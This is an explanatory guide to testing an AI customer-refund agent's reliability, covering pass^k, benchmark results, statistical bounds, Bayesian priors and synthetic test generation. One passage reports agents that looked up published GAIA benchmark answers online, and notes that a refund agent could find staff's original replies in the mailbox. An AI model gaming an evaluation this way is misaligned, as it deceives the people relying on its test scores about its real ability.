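*τ-bench* (Yao, Shinn and colleagues, 2024) introduced a measure of this kind of reliability. The benchmark has 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks. In each task, a language model plays a customer, and the agent must handle the request using a set of tools and following a written policy. Software compares the final state of the database with the only correct one, and checks that the agent gave the customer any information the task required.

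Pass^k is the chance that k attempts at the same task all succeed, averaged across tasks. If an agent runs a task n times, the estimate for that task is the fraction of all possible sets of k runs that contain only successes. With four successes in five runs, six of the ten possible pairs contain only successes, so the estimated pass^2 is 60%.

In the retail tasks, GPT-4o, now an old model, succeeded about 61% of the time on one attempt but only about 25% of the time on eight in a row. With a 61% chance on every task, it would have succeeded eight times in a row only 2% of the time. Instead, it solved some tasks almost every time and others rarely, so its runs on the same task were highly correlated.

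The wholesaler's agent will handle each real request once, so the success rate on a single attempt is the right measure for predicting the number of wrong refunds a year. The pass^k score matters for treating customers equally. Two cafés with the same complaint should get the same answer, and a customer whose invalid claim was refused shouldn't be able to get the money by asking again. Consistent failures are also easier to manage than intermittent ones, because if the agent always fails on one type of request, such as part-deliveries, staff can take over those requests.

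### How reliable recent agents are

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026), Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026. They used GAIA's 165 tasks and 26 of τ-bench's airline tasks, leaving out 24 in which other researchers had found errors. They ran each task five times, reworded it five ways and, in a separate test, made tools fail at random. The scores below come from the team's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which covers both benchmarks.

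| Dimension | What it covers | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs have the same outcome, similar steps and similar costs | Outcome scores from 0.55 to 0.87, where 1 is best |
| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with rewording, tool faults and new data formats | Models kept 76–96% of their accuracy after rewording and 81–100% with tool faults |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's stated confidence matches its success | Recent models judge their overall success rate better, but often can't tell which tasks they got wrong |
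| Safety | How often the agent breaks rules, and how badly | Recent models break fewer rules; wrong charges and refunds are the most common violation |

The outcome score for a task is (2p − 1)², where p is the share of runs that succeeded. Four successes in five runs give 0.36. An agent that always fails scores a perfect 1, so consistency is of little value without accuracy. The least accurate model in the table succeeded on 16.7% of attempts but scored 0.80. Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan's summary of the first draft, *Towards a science of AI agent reliability*, gives a lower range of 30% to 75%. That range came from a faulty formula, since corrected, which gave zero to any task with mixed results.

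The researchers set the models' temperature, which controls deliberate randomness, to zero wherever they could, but the results still varied. A firm therefore still needs repeated runs at that setting.

Rewording is a particular concern for an agent that reads customers' emails. The researchers' versions imitated hurried typing, with abbreviations, missing words and small errors. In *Robustness on τ-bench (airline, clean)*, an earlier set of results for 13 agents, all but one kept at least 95% of their accuracy when tools failed. After rewording, the agents kept between 74% and 100%. Among newer results, *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 79.5% accuracy and no loss from rewording, while *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* lists 60.3% accuracy, of which the model kept 87% after rewording. GPT-5.2's loss amounts to only two of the 26 tasks, so it's weak evidence of a difference between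 the models. The wholesaler should try several wordings of each test email but count them as one case.

The good results with tool faults are less reassuring than they look. The test software triggered a fault in 20% of calls, but according to the published code it then retried the call itself up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of recovery. At those rates, the agent would see a fault in only about 2% of calls. The code also leaves out the fault that matters most for refunds, where the payment goes through but the confirmation gets lost. In the test, a failed call did nothing, so trying again was safe. With a real payment, an agent that tried again after a lost confirmation would pay twice, so the wholesaler should test this case itself.

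### Cases that helped to build the agent

If an agent fails on 10% of requests because of ten separate faults, each affecting 1%, a test on 20 cases will expose about two of the faults on average. The owner fixes those two and reruns the same cases, and the agent passes all 20. Its failure rate has fallen to about 8%, but the perfect score is not evidence of that, because the owner kept working until these cases passed. They would have passed even if the agent still failed on 40% of other requests.

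Old cases are still useful for checking that a later change hasn't broken something. They just can't count towards the upper bound.

Professional evaluators make this mistake too. In December 2025 the maintainers of *TAU-bench Airline*, a public leaderboard, removed all the results for one agent design because its built-in examples included cases from the test. An agent can also find the answers by itself. Rabanser and colleagues discovered that some agents went straight to websites that published the answers to the benchmark GAIA. A refund agent that can search the firm's mailbox could find the reply staff originally sent.

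The wholesaler could split its 40 cases evenly into a building set and a testing set. It should do this before anyone studies the cases. Someone can sort them by type, such as damage, short delivery and change of mind, and then randomly assign half of each type to each set. Complaints about the same incident should go in the same set. Staff would use ten of the building cases to check the definition of failure, and the owner would use the other ten to write and correct the agent's instructions.

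If the agent passes all 20 testing cases, the upper bound on its failure rate is 13.9%, or about 109 failures a year. An agent with a 20% failure rate has only a 1% chance of passing all 20, so the test would very likely catch it. But an agent with a 10% failure rate would pass 12% of the time, and one with a 5% rate would pass 36% of the time. If the agent is built mostly with invented cases, the owner could hold back 30 real ones for testing, and passing all 30 would lower the bound to 9.5%.

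If the agent fails on one of the 20 cases and the owner fixes the agent, the owner needs fresh cases to test the new version. The failed case is no longer a fair test, and neither are the other 19, which are probably easier than average because the old version could already handle them.

### Choosing among several versions

The owner may want to try several sets of instructions and keep the best. Picking a lucky version makes the upper bound misleading, as explained earlier, and the observed failure rate too low. Suppose ten versions each have a true failure rate of 10%, and their failures are unrelated. If all ten were tested on the same 20 cases, the winner's observed failure rate would average only 1.4%, but it would still fail on 10% of new requests. Real versions are similar and tend to fail on the same cases, which reduces the bias but doesn't remove it.

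The best solution is to choose the version using the building set and run only the winner on the testing set. *Contain, Conform, Compare* does this on a larger scale, screening candidates on 48 tasks and confirming them on another 128. If the owner has already tried all ten versions on the 20 testing cases, replacing 0.05 in the formula with 0.05/10 still gives a valid bound for the winner, but the bound rises to 23.3%.

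Twenty cases are also too few to rank similar versions of the agent. Only the cases on which two versions differ help to show which is better, and Mustahsan and colleagues recommend a test based on those cases alone. When there are few of them, the test compares the result with tossing a coin for each one. If one version passes all 20 cases and another passes 18, they differ on two, and the first of two equally good versions would win both a quarter of the time. Even if one version wins every disagreement, there must be at least five for the difference to be significant at the usual 5% level.

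### Testing each step separately

A refund has roughly four steps: finding the order, deciding what the customer is due, paying, and writing the reply. The wholesaler has few complete cases but plenty of material for testing some of the steps. Staff can use almost any old email about an order to test whether the agent finds the right record. To test the decision, they can write short summaries of imaginary claims and work out the correct answer from the policy.

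Suppose the agent passes all 300 tests of each of its four steps. The upper bound on each step's failure rate is then 1.0%, and the four bounds add up to 4.0%. Adding them is valid because a run can fail only if at least one step fails. To keep 95% confidence in the total, each calculation must use 0.05/4 instead of 0.05, the same kind of adjustment as for the three severity levels. This raises the total to 5.8%.

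This is more cautious than necessary because it assumes that every step's failure rate is as high as its bound. If the four failure rates add up to 1%, the agent's chance of passing all 1,200 tests is about e^(−300 × 0.01), or 5%, however the 1% is divided among the steps. The combined record therefore supports a bound of 1.0% for the whole run. The wholesaler would need about 300 complete cases, collected over 20 weeks, to get the same bound.

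The least-tested step limits how much the firm gains from testing steps separately. If the decision step has been tested only 40 times, all without failure, the upper bound on the failure rate for the whole run is 7.2%, no matter how often the firm tests the payment step, because all of the agent's failures could occur in the decision step.

The larger problem is that a step test starts from a situation somebody prepared. In *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints*, Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues (2026) analyse this problem for a different purpose, to show that an agent is unlikely to complete a dangerous task with many steps. Their calculations apply to real use only if results from prepared situations carry over to every situation the agent reaches by itself. They call this the transport assumption and note that the step tests do not check it.

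For refunds, the assumption can easily fail. Suppose the first step summarizes a customer's email by order number, delivery date and type of claim. The customer also mentions that the firm has already credited one of the broken items by phone. The agent leaves this out, but the first step passes because all the required fields are correct. The decision step passes its own tests because they use summaries written by staff, who always include earlier credits. In real use, the agent refunds the credited item again. If 4% of emails contain a detail like this, the agent makes about 31 such mistakes a year, even though the step tests gave an upper bound of 1.0%.

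Multiplying failure rates can also mislead a firm when the failures share a cause. Suppose the agent makes a wrong decision on 5% of requests, and a second model that checks its work misses 5% of wrong decisions. Multiplying the rates suggests that 0.25% of requests end in an uncaught wrong decision. But if both models misread the same sentence in the policy, the checker may miss nearly every mistake, leaving the rate close to 5%. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues give a similar example, in which one hidden factor decides the result of both steps, so the chance of passing both equals the chance of passing one.

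The wholesaler can make its step tests more realistic by saving the agent's own summaries from complete runs and starting the decision tests from those. It still needs complete cases, although a set of 20 has only a 56% chance of including an email with the kind of detail that affects 4% of requests. Step tests are most trustworthy for ordinary software whose behaviour doesn't depend on what the agent wrote earlier, such as a payment tool that rejects any card not on the order.

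## What earlier knowledge can add

A firm usually knows something about its agent before the first test. The supplier may have published scores, another wholesaler may have used the same product for a year, and the payment tool may make some failures impossible. The exact upper bound leaves this knowledge out, but a Bayesian calculation can include it through the prior, which is the firm's starting belief about the failure rate. A good prior can save weeks of waiting for real cases. With only 30 or 40 cases, though, the result can depend mostly on the prior.

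### A prior worth 98 cases

The usual prior for a failure rate is a Beta distribution, because updating it takes only addition. After k failures in n cases, Beta(a, b) becomes Beta(a + k, b + n − k). A Beta(1, 99) prior, whose mean failure rate is 1%, is therefore equivalent to starting from the uniform prior, Beta(1, 1), and seeing 98 cases with no failures.

Suppose the wholesaler adopts Beta(1, 99) as its prior and the agent then handles 30 real cases correctly. The belief becomes Beta(1, 129), and anyone who accepts the prior should be 95% sure that the failure rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/129), or 2.3%. But the prior alone gave a bound of 3.0% before anybody had run the agent, so the 30 real cases lowered the bound by only 0.7 percentage points.

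| Prior | Clean cases added to a uniform prior | Bound before testing | Bound after 30 clean cases | Bound after 3 failures in 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Beta(1, 1) | 0 | 95% | 9.2% | 23.2% |
| Beta(1, 20) | 19 | 13.9% | 5.8% | 14.8% |
| Beta(1, 99) | 98 | 3.0% | 2.3% | 5.9% |

The bottom right figure should worry the owner because it puts the agent's failure rate below 5.9%, even though the agent has just failed on 10% of its test cases. An agent with a 1% failure rate would fail on three or more of 30 cases only about 0.3% of the time, so the sensible response is to drop the prior.

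One safeguard is to try several priors. Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models*, calculate results for a set of plausible priors and report the range. For the wholesaler's 30 clean cases, the three priors above give bounds from 2.3% to 9.2%, so the lower figure depends heavily on the choice of prior.

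### Assuming the worst about everything else

A Beta prior also commits the owner to exact probabilities that no one could defend. Beta(1, 99), for example, implies a 37% chance that the failure rate is above 1% and a 1.8% chance that it is above 4%. In conservative Bayesian inference, the owner states only the beliefs that have evidence behind them. Of all the priors that fit those beliefs, the method then uses the one that gives the lowest confidence in the agent.

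Say the owner is willing to state one thing, that there is a probability t that the failure rate is at most e. After n clean cases, how confident can the owner be that the rate is at most some higher figure, b? The worst prior follows in two steps:

- The probability t must lie somewhere between 0 and e. In that range a clean record is least likely at e itself, so the worst prior puts all of t there. An agent with failure rate e passes n cases with probability (1 − e)^n.
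- The remaining 1 − t must lie above e. It does the most damage just above b, where the claim is false but the agent still has the best chance of passing. That chance is practically (1 − b)^n.

Only two possibilities are left, and Bayes' rule compares them:

confidence ≥ t(1 − e)^n / [t(1 − e)^n + (1 − t)(1 − b)^n]

*Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) reviews this result before extending it. No prior that fits the owner's statement can give a lower figure.

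If e = 0.1%, b = 5% and there are 30 clean cases, then (1 − e)^30 is 0.970 and (1 − b)^30 is 0.215. With t = 0.5, the confidence is 0.485 / (0.485 + 0.107), or 82%. With t = 0.8, it is 94.8%.

| t | Confidence after 30 clean cases | Clean cases needed for 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 33% | 103 |
| 0.2 | 53% | 87 |
| 0.5 | 82% | 59 |
| 0.8 | 95% | 31 |
| 0.9 | 98% | 15 |

At t = 0.5 the wholesaler needs 59 clean cases, the same number the exact method requires without a prior. So this kind of prior reduces testing only if the owner thinks the agent is more likely than not to be excellent. The choice of e matters less, since raising it from 0.1% to 1% lowers the confidence at t = 0.8 only from 95% to 93%. A belief about 1% is also much easier to defend.

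This caution becomes a drawback once the agent fails. After a single failure, the worst prior puts the probability t on a failure rate of exactly zero. An agent with that rate could not have failed, so the confidence drops to zero. The owner can prevent this by also assuming that no agent of this kind fails on fewer than 0.01% of requests, which is hardly controversial. Even then, one failure in 30 cases leaves a confidence of about 3% at t = 0.8.

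Salako and Muhammad (2025), in *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems*, describe a similar collapse for predictions of future success. They argue that the result is not too conservative, because the owner has stated nothing that would rule out the bad explanation. They also show how many more clean tests this caution requires. To be 99% sure that the next 46 requests will go well, an assessor with a uniform prior needs 4,602 clean cases, while one who states only part of that prior needs between 39,294 and 46,861, depending on which part. The method is useful to the wholesaler for a test that it expects the agent to pass without failures. If a few failures are likely, the exact bound is more informative.

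### What could justify the starting belief

The value of t needs its own evidence. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, consider a development method that has succeeded in all n of its previous uses. With no other knowledge of the method, the probability that it succeeds next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). By this formula, t = 0.8 requires three earlier agents, built in the same way for similar work, all with failure rates of 0.1% or less. Showing that one agent's failure rate is that low takes 2,995 cases without a failure. A supplier with many customers might have such records, but the wholesaler doesn't.

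With no earlier agents, the formula gives 0.5. This assumes that half of all such agents fail on no more than one refund in a thousand, so it isn't a neutral choice. GPT-5.5 failed about one in five of the simulated airline tasks described earlier. Those tasks are probably harder than most refunds, but one in five is far more than one in a thousand.

A companion paper, *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022), lists other kinds of evidence that can help: formal analysis of the code, the system's performance in operation, the record of similar systems and better development methods. The wholesaler's best evidence is the payment tool that rejects any card not on the order. It is a short piece of ordinary code that a developer can read and test thoroughly, so a t of 0.9 or more is reasonable for payments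 to the wrong card. The owner should set t separately for each kind of failure, because the payment tool is not evidence of whether the agent will refuse a valid claim.

### When more clean results lower confidence

The formula also assumes that the test results are independent. Salako and Zhao studied the effect of slightly doubting this assumption. In one example, an assessor wants to show that a nuclear plant's safety system fails on no more than one demand in 10,000, and puts a 5% probability on the results being positively correlated. They found that as tests without failures accumulate, the conservative confidence rises, peaks and then falls towards zero.

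Test results are positively correlated when one success makes the next more likely. This can happen because the test cases are all easy or because the grader misses failures. In the extreme case, an agent that passes the first test passes all the others, however bad it is. A long clean record could then mean either an excellent agent or a faulty test. The faulty test becomes a better explanation as the record grows, because even an excellent agent eventually fails and a sufficiently faulty test would hide those failures.

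The same worst-case calculation applies to the wholesaler. The values are still t = 0.8, e = 0.1% and b = 5%, but 5 percentage points of probability move from "bad agent, independent results" to "bad agent, perfectly correlated results". An agent of the second kind passes any number of tests with probability 0.95, so the denominator gains a term, 0.05 × 0.95, that doesn't shrink as the number of tests grows.

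| Clean cases | Confidence if results are certainly independent | Confidence with a 5% doubt |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 94.8% | 90.7% |
| 100 | 99.8% | 93.7% |
| 300 | over 99.9% | 92.6% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 86.1% |
| 3,000 | over 99.9% | 45.6% |

The wholesaler will never collect enough real cases to see most of the fall in confidence, but the ceiling does affect the business. Confidence peaks at about 100 cases without reaching 95%. More tests of the same kind cannot raise it to that level, but checking the test itself can. For example, the owner could add a few runs with deliberate faults, such as a refund paid twice, to the pile that staff grade. If staff catch them all, it becomes much less plausible that the agent passed only because staff miss faults. Using varied cases from real work similarly reduces the worry that the test was too easy.

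There are two exceptions. If the software might have no faults, which would make e zero, confidence levels off at 94.4% with these figures instead of falling. This could apply to the payment tool but hardly to the agent. A few failures can also help. Salako and Zhao show that failures followed by a long run of successes rule out perfect correlation, so confidence can then approach certainty, though only with far more testing.

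### Borrowing from vendors and other firms

A vendor's benchmark score is the easiest outside evidence to find, but it is usually the hardest to apply to a different workflow. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) treats a score as a property of one fixed set-up (the model, the software around it and its tools) on one mix of tasks. In the paper's example, an agent succeeds on 20% of one kind of task and 80% of another. If the first kind makes up three-quarters of the work, the overall success rate is 35%. If it makes up only a quarter, the rate is 65%. Running the benchmark more often doesn't correct for a difference between its mix of tasks and the workflow's.

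A vendor can partly solve this by publishing results for each type of request, so that the wholesaler can weight them by its own shares of damage claims, short deliveries and returns. The score still applies to the wholesaler only if the vendor used the same model version and similar tools, and counted the same things as failures. For most small firms, vendor scores can help in choosing which agent to test, but they are too weak to justify testing it less.

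The record of the same product at a similar firm is more useful. Another catering supplier receives much the same complaints, and its agent may use the same model and payment system. Littlewood and Strigini identify two uncertainties in this kind of argument. The sample from the other firms may be small, and the new system may not belong to the same population. An assessor can use statistics to deal with the small sample, but would need a convincing measure of similarity to deal with the second problem, and Littlewood and Strigini write that none exists. They add that the same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another.

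The wholesaler should ask how the other firm found its failures and who chose that firm as a reference. A record of no complaints in 5,000 refunds doesn't establish 5,000 clean cases, because few customers complain about being paid too much, and a vendor will suggest its happiest customers. If the answers are good, the wholesaler could count each of the other firm's graded cases as a fraction of a case. For example, the 98 extra cases in Beta(1, 99) could represent 980 clean refunds elsewhere, each counted as a tenth of a case. No formula gives that fraction, so the owner should state it openly and also show the result without the other firm's cases.

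Pooled data from many firms could replace some of that guesswork, because it shows how much firms differ. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (2026) pools different kinds of task with a model that would also work for firms. Each firm's success rate comes from a shared Beta(μν, (1 − μ)ν) distribution, where μ is the average success rate and ν measures how alike the firms are. The pooled data determine both. The estimate for each firm then combines μ with the firm's own results, and μ counts as much as ν of the firm's own cases. A firm with few cases therefore relies more on the other firms' data, and its own results count for more as they accumulate.

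With μ = 99% and ν = 100, the prior for the failure rate is Beta(1, 99). That prior would be reasonable if records from many similar firms showed an average failure rate of 1%, with a typical spread of about one percentage point. The firms would have to define failure the same way, and the records would have to include firms that gave up on the product. Good shared records have been slow to appear in software generally. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, call the lack of recorded results from 20 years of practice "an important missed opportunity" and want the field to counter commercial incentives for secrecy.

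### The limits described in 1993

Littlewood and Strigini's 1993 paper was about software whose failure could kill people, such as aircraft controls that must have fewer than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. In *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, published the same year, NASA researchers Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to test whether software meets such a requirement. If a system has a one-in-a-billion chance of failing during a ten-hour flight, one copy on test would run for an average of 1.14 million years before its first failure. With 10,000 copies, the average wait would still be 114 years.

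Littlewood and Strigini imagine a system that needs an even chance of running for a million hours without failure, and a 1,000-hour test that finds nothing wrong. They work out what an assessor would have to believe before the test to justify accepting the system after it. In their two examples, the assessor must already put the chance of a failure-free million hours at 46% or 50%, so the test adds almost nothing. Combining a clean test with a good record for the development method gives more confidence than either alone, but they conclude that the improvement is not dramatic.

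They calculate that, without a strong prior, a period without failure gives only an even chance of another as long. Similarly, for refunds with a uniform prior, the chance of m more clean cases after n clean ones is (n + 1)/(n + m + 1). After 40 clean cases, the wholesaler has a 51% chance that the next 40 will be clean and a 5% chance of a year without a failure.

Repairing faults as they appear has limits too, because the common ones show up first. In one command and control system that Littlewood and Strigini analysed, the average running time between failures rose less than fourfold after nearly 12 times as much testing. Having several programs check each other doesn't solve the problem either. Butler and Finelli cite an experiment in which Knight and Leveson ran 27 separately written versions of a program on a million inputs. Versions failed together far more often than they would have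 if their failures were independent.

These limits apply to the wholesaler's critical failures, though they still allow modest claims, such as a 5% failure rate. If the owner would accept one payment to the wrong card every ten years, the acceptable rate is one in 7,800 requests. By the rule of three, supporting that claim takes about 23,400 cases without such an error, or 30 years of requests. Littlewood and Strigini's solution is to design the surrounding system so that nobody has to rely on the complex software being that reliable. For the wholesaler, that means relying on the payment tool's card check, which is simple enough to examine in full.

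Butler and Finelli allow one exception, for slow systems that testers can run much faster than real life. A system that receives one input a month, and takes a tenth of a second to test on each, would need only 16 days of testing for their one-in-a-billion example. A refund agent that gets 15 requests a week also fits this exception, since it could work through thousands in a few days. But the calculation depends on having a supply of representative inputs. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini agree that cheap computing has made very long simulated tests possible, and say that the doubt then shifts to whether the test set-up and the grading can be trusted.

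## Generating synthetic test cases

The wholesaler can add to its 40 real cases by inventing others from its one-page policy, its order database and the agent's tools. The policy determines the right answer to each request, and the tools determine what the agent can do about it. Because the agent will look up the order, every invented customer needs an invented order. The wholesaler can put these orders in a copy of the database, which also keeps real customers' details out of the test.

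The quickest method is to ask a language model for 50 refund emails with the correct responses, but many of the results would be unusable. In *EDGEGEN*, Abichandani, Chong and colleagues (2026) tried this method for three sets of tasks. Although the prompt included the tools, the agent's instructions and part of the database, between 30% and 60% of the generated cases were rejected. Older generators have similar faults. In a test case from one of them, a customer asks for a flight from San Francisco, which the simulated airline doesn't serve, so no agent could pass.

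### How EDGEGEN builds a case

EDGEGEN, which the team built at the software company SAP, splits the job into smaller steps:

1. A language model reads the policy and lists its rules, each in a form like "when X happens, the agent must do Y".
2. The program samples a sequence of tools. One tool can follow another if it needs something that the first returns, as when an order lookup returns the card reference for a refund. The policy may forbid a sequence that the tools allow, so a model picks one that fits the policy.
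3. The program chooses which rules the request will challenge. With none, the case is an ordinary request. With one, the case isolates that rule, and with several it tests whether the agent can apply them together. A model removes combinations that contradict each other.
4. A model searches the database for rows that make the case possible, such as a customer whose order is too old to refund. If there are none, the program goes back to step 2.
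5. A model writes the customer's request and the expected response, using the names, dates and order numbers from those rows. The expected response is a short list of statements, such as "the agent refuses the exchange".
6. The program verifies the case. Database queries check that the rows exist and support the story, and a second check asks whether the agent's tools allow the expected response. If the agent is supposed to refuse, the records must contain the reason for refusing. The program discards any case that fails and starts again.

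In one of the resulting retail cases, a customer asks to exchange a steel water bottle for a hoodie. The case tests two rules: the agent must confirm the customer's identity first, and it may exchange an item only for another version of the same product. The agent passes if it asks for an email address, or a name and postcode, and then refuses the exchange.

A request either challenges a rule or doesn't, so n rules give 2^n combinations. Five rules give 32 combinations, and twenty give more than a million. EDGEGEN limits the number by using only the five rules that the model ranks as most important. The researchers counted 32 rules in the airline policy by hand, so the combinations leave out most of them, and passing every case would be little evidence that an agent follows the omitted rules.

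A firm with more than five rules could instead test each rule alone and every pair of rules. Ten rules would need 56 cases: 1 that challenges no rule, 10 that challenge one rule each, and 45 that challenge a pair. This would miss faults that appear only when a request challenges three rules at once, but those are probably uncommon with a one-page policy.

### What the experiments measured

Abichandani and colleagues mainly tested whether synthetic cases improve agents. They generated 15 tasks for each of three benchmarks: ToolSandbox, which involves phone settings and messages, and the airline and retail parts of τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. GPT-5.4 attempted each task eight times, and the researchers trained six smaller models on its successful attempts. They then tested those models on tasks written by people, ten each for airline and retail and 15 for ToolSandbox. A model judge scored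 the agents on progress, which is how much of the expected response they achieved.

Average progress rose for all six models on all three benchmarks. The largest relative gain on the airline tasks was 42%, for the smallest Qwen model, whose score rose from 0.26 to 0.37. With ten tasks, going from complete failure to complete success on just one would raise the score by a similar amount, 0.10.

The synthetic cases also helped without any training. When a program used them to rewrite a small Gemma model's instructions and tool descriptions, the model's airline score rose from 0.43 to 0.56. With human-written cases, it rose to 0.51. For GPT-5.4, the human-written cases worked slightly better.

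Estimating a failure rate is harder than improving an agent. A case can help improve an agent even if its expected response is too loose or such a request would arrive once in ten years, but an estimate needs correct expected responses and a realistic mix of requests. When Abichandani and colleagues examined 20 runs that had received full marks, they could confirm only ten as correct, six of ten for the airline and four of ten for ToolSandbox. In the others, the expected response was wrong or too loose, the task lacked a detail, or the judge had made a mistake. The sample is small, so the true share of correct runs could plausibly be anywhere from 27% to 73%.

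### Where the correct answer comes from

A language model writes EDGEGEN's expected responses, which is the weakest part of the method. Several other systems from 2026 obtain or check expected responses differently.

One option is to produce two readings of the policy and compare them. In *MANTRA*, Anand, Chatzi and colleagues (2026) have a model write a list of checks for each case and, separately, a formal description of which actions the policy allows at each point. A solver, a program that searches for solutions to a set of logical statements, then looks for a sequence of up to 16 tool calls that passes the checks but violates the formal description, or the reverse. If it finds one, at least one of the readings is probably wrong, and a model proposes a repair. Of 703 generated cases, 297 passed this process, and the researchers removed 12 of those after inspecting them.

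The researchers found no case in which both readings contained the same mistake. But GPT-5.4 wrote both from the same text, so it could misread an ambiguous sentence the same way twice, and the solver would find no conflict. A small firm can get much of the benefit without a solver by having two employees write the expected outcomes separately.

Quan, Wang and colleagues (2026) report a less favourable result in *AgenTest*. They ran MANTRA's airline, retail and telecoms cases on two agents, reviewed the 281 failures that MANTRA's checks reported for one of them, and confirmed 16. Part of the gap comes from MANTRA's set-up, which tells the agent to finish without asking the customer anything. The reviewers did not count it as a fault when an agent stopped to ask, or when it acted without the confirmation that the policy requires. They were also judging a competitor to their own system. Even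 so, the wholesaler should read every reported failure before it changes the agent, because the fault may be in the test case.

Tool specifications, which list each tool's name, purpose and inputs, are easier to obtain than a good policy. *Agent Seer* (Karumuri, Vemula and Lopes Pegna, 2026) used only these specifications to generate 337 scenarios for seven sets of tools. A model invented the request, the expected tool calls and the data that the tools return. A model judge gave the expected calls an average score of 0.91 out of 1, but only 42% had perfect arguments (the values passed to a tool). The arguments for a refund include the order number and the amount, so an almost correct call could still refund the wrong amount.

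Grading an agent's arguments as well as its choice of tool can also change its score substantially. In *EnterpriseSynth* (Thimmaraju, Vidra and Setty, 2026), doing so lowered accuracy from 48.9% to 21.3%. Karumuri and colleagues call their reliance on model-written answers the most significant limitation, and they had no people check the scenarios. The wholesaler has a more basic problem, because a specification may show that the refund tool needs an amount and a card, but it doesn't contain the 30-day limit.

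Past conversations show what staff actually do, including habits that nobody wrote down. In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills* (2026), Laskar, Singh and colleagues at the phone software company Dialpad started with about 350,000 support transcripts. Models grouped these into 858 workflows, which model filtering and expert review reduced to 80. A model then generated 1,800 scenarios from the 80 workflows, and the researchers kept 500 that GPT-5.5 could complete. This last filter removes broken scenarios but also valid ones that are too hard for GPT-5.5, so the remaining set is probably easier than real work. The grading is also uncertain, since GPT-5.4's pass rate ranged from 34% to 59% depending on which of five model judges graded it.

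The wholesaler has far fewer than 350,000 transcripts, but its staff can list the kinds of request they remember settling by phone. They should note what they did in each case, and the owner should decide whether it was right, because a workflow copied from past practice will include past mistakes.

Expected answers are most dependable when code calculates them. In *The Era by Eon Benchmark*, Gruenbaum, Porat and colleagues (2026) generate the records of an entire fictional company and use ordinary code to work out the answer to each question from those records. For questions about the company's internal databases, the program also adds near misses, which are records that meet all but one of the question's conditions. It then tries several "lazy" methods that ignore a condition. If one of them still gets the right answer, the question is too easy to be a good test. Another check, which confirms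 that an agent can reach the answer through its tools, caught a question that depended on an internal identifier no tool would show.

The system's realism score rose from 61.8 to 97.0 out of 100 across 23 fictional companies. The score measures agreement with targets that Eon, the firm behind the benchmark, took from its own data, published statistics and some estimates. The developers revised the generator to raise the score. It is therefore better evidence that the records look plausible than that they match any particular business. The questions in the published comparison are about facts that code can calculate exactly, such as the number of open sales opportunities. For refunds, a spreadsheet can count the days since delivery and add up the damaged items, but a person still has to decide what the policy means.

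### A grid for the refund policy

The wholesaler can use the same methods by hand. For example, three of the policy's rules apply to a claim for damaged goods: the customer must write within 30 days of delivery, the claim needs a photograph, and staff decide refunds of £250 or more. Each rule has two possible outcomes, which gives 2^3 = 8 combinations. In these cases the damaged goods are boxes of wine glasses at £18 each.

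| Case | Days since delivery | Photograph | Amount | Expected outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 | Yes | £36 | Refund £36 |
| 2 | 31 | Yes | £36 | Refuse |
| 3 | 30 | No | £36 | Ask for a photograph and pay nothing yet |
| 4 | 30 | Yes | £270 | Pass to staff |
| 5 | 31 | No | £36 | Refuse without asking for a photograph |
| 6 | 31 | Yes | £270 | Pass to staff |
| 7 | 30 | No | £270 | Pass to staff |
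| 8 | 31 | No | £270 | Pass to staff |

The policy doesn't settle cases 3, 6, 7 and 8. It requires a photograph but doesn't cover what to do if one is missing. It reserves refunds of £250 or more for staff but doesn't cover claims of that size that may be refused, such as a late claim for £270. In the table, the owner has decided that the agent should ask for a missing photograph and that staff should see every claim of £250 or more. Both decisions should go into the policy before testing starts. Finding these gaps may justify the effort of writing the cases, even if the agent passes them all.

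The owner can also try the lazy methods on the grid, which catches each of them. An agent that ignores the date gets cases 2 and 5 wrong, one that ignores the photograph gets case 3 wrong, and one that ignores the amount gets cases 4, 6, 7 and 8 wrong. An agent that passed every case to staff would match the expected outcome in only four of the eight. The other four would be unnecessary hand-overs, though not failures under the firm's definition.

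Each row then has to become a complete case. Quan and colleagues use a format from software testing called Given–When–Then: the facts that hold at the start, the request, and what the agent must or must not do. This is case 2:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Given | A hotel's order 3107, for 20 boxes of wine glasses at £18 each, arrived on 2 March. The hotel paid by card and has had no refund on the order. Today is 2 April. |
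| When | The hotel emails: "Two boxes of the wine glasses had breakages, photo attached. They came about three weeks ago. Could you refund us?" The photograph shows broken glasses in two boxes. |
| Then | The agent pays nothing and sends one reply, which refuses the claim because it came 31 days after delivery. No other record changes. |
| Required steps | Open order 3107, check the delivery date, look for earlier refunds and open the photograph. |

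The hotel has the date wrong, as real customers often do, so an agent that relies on the email will pay £36. Case 1 uses the same email but moves the delivery to 3 March, which makes the refund due. An agent that gives the same answer to both cases isn't checking the date properly.

Before using the case, the owner should read only the "Given" and "When" parts, work out the answer from the policy, and then compare it with the "Then" part, because it is easy to agree with a plausible answer after reading it. The owner should also count the days and check that the record for order 3107 in the copied database matches the case.

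This check may reveal problems with the rules as well as the case. The owner might realise that staff would never refuse a regular customer for being one day late, which is another unwritten exception to settle before testing. The owner might also notice that the definition of failure requires the agent to open the photograph even when the claim is too late. Dropping that requirement for late claims would avoid failing an agent for sensibly skipping the photograph.

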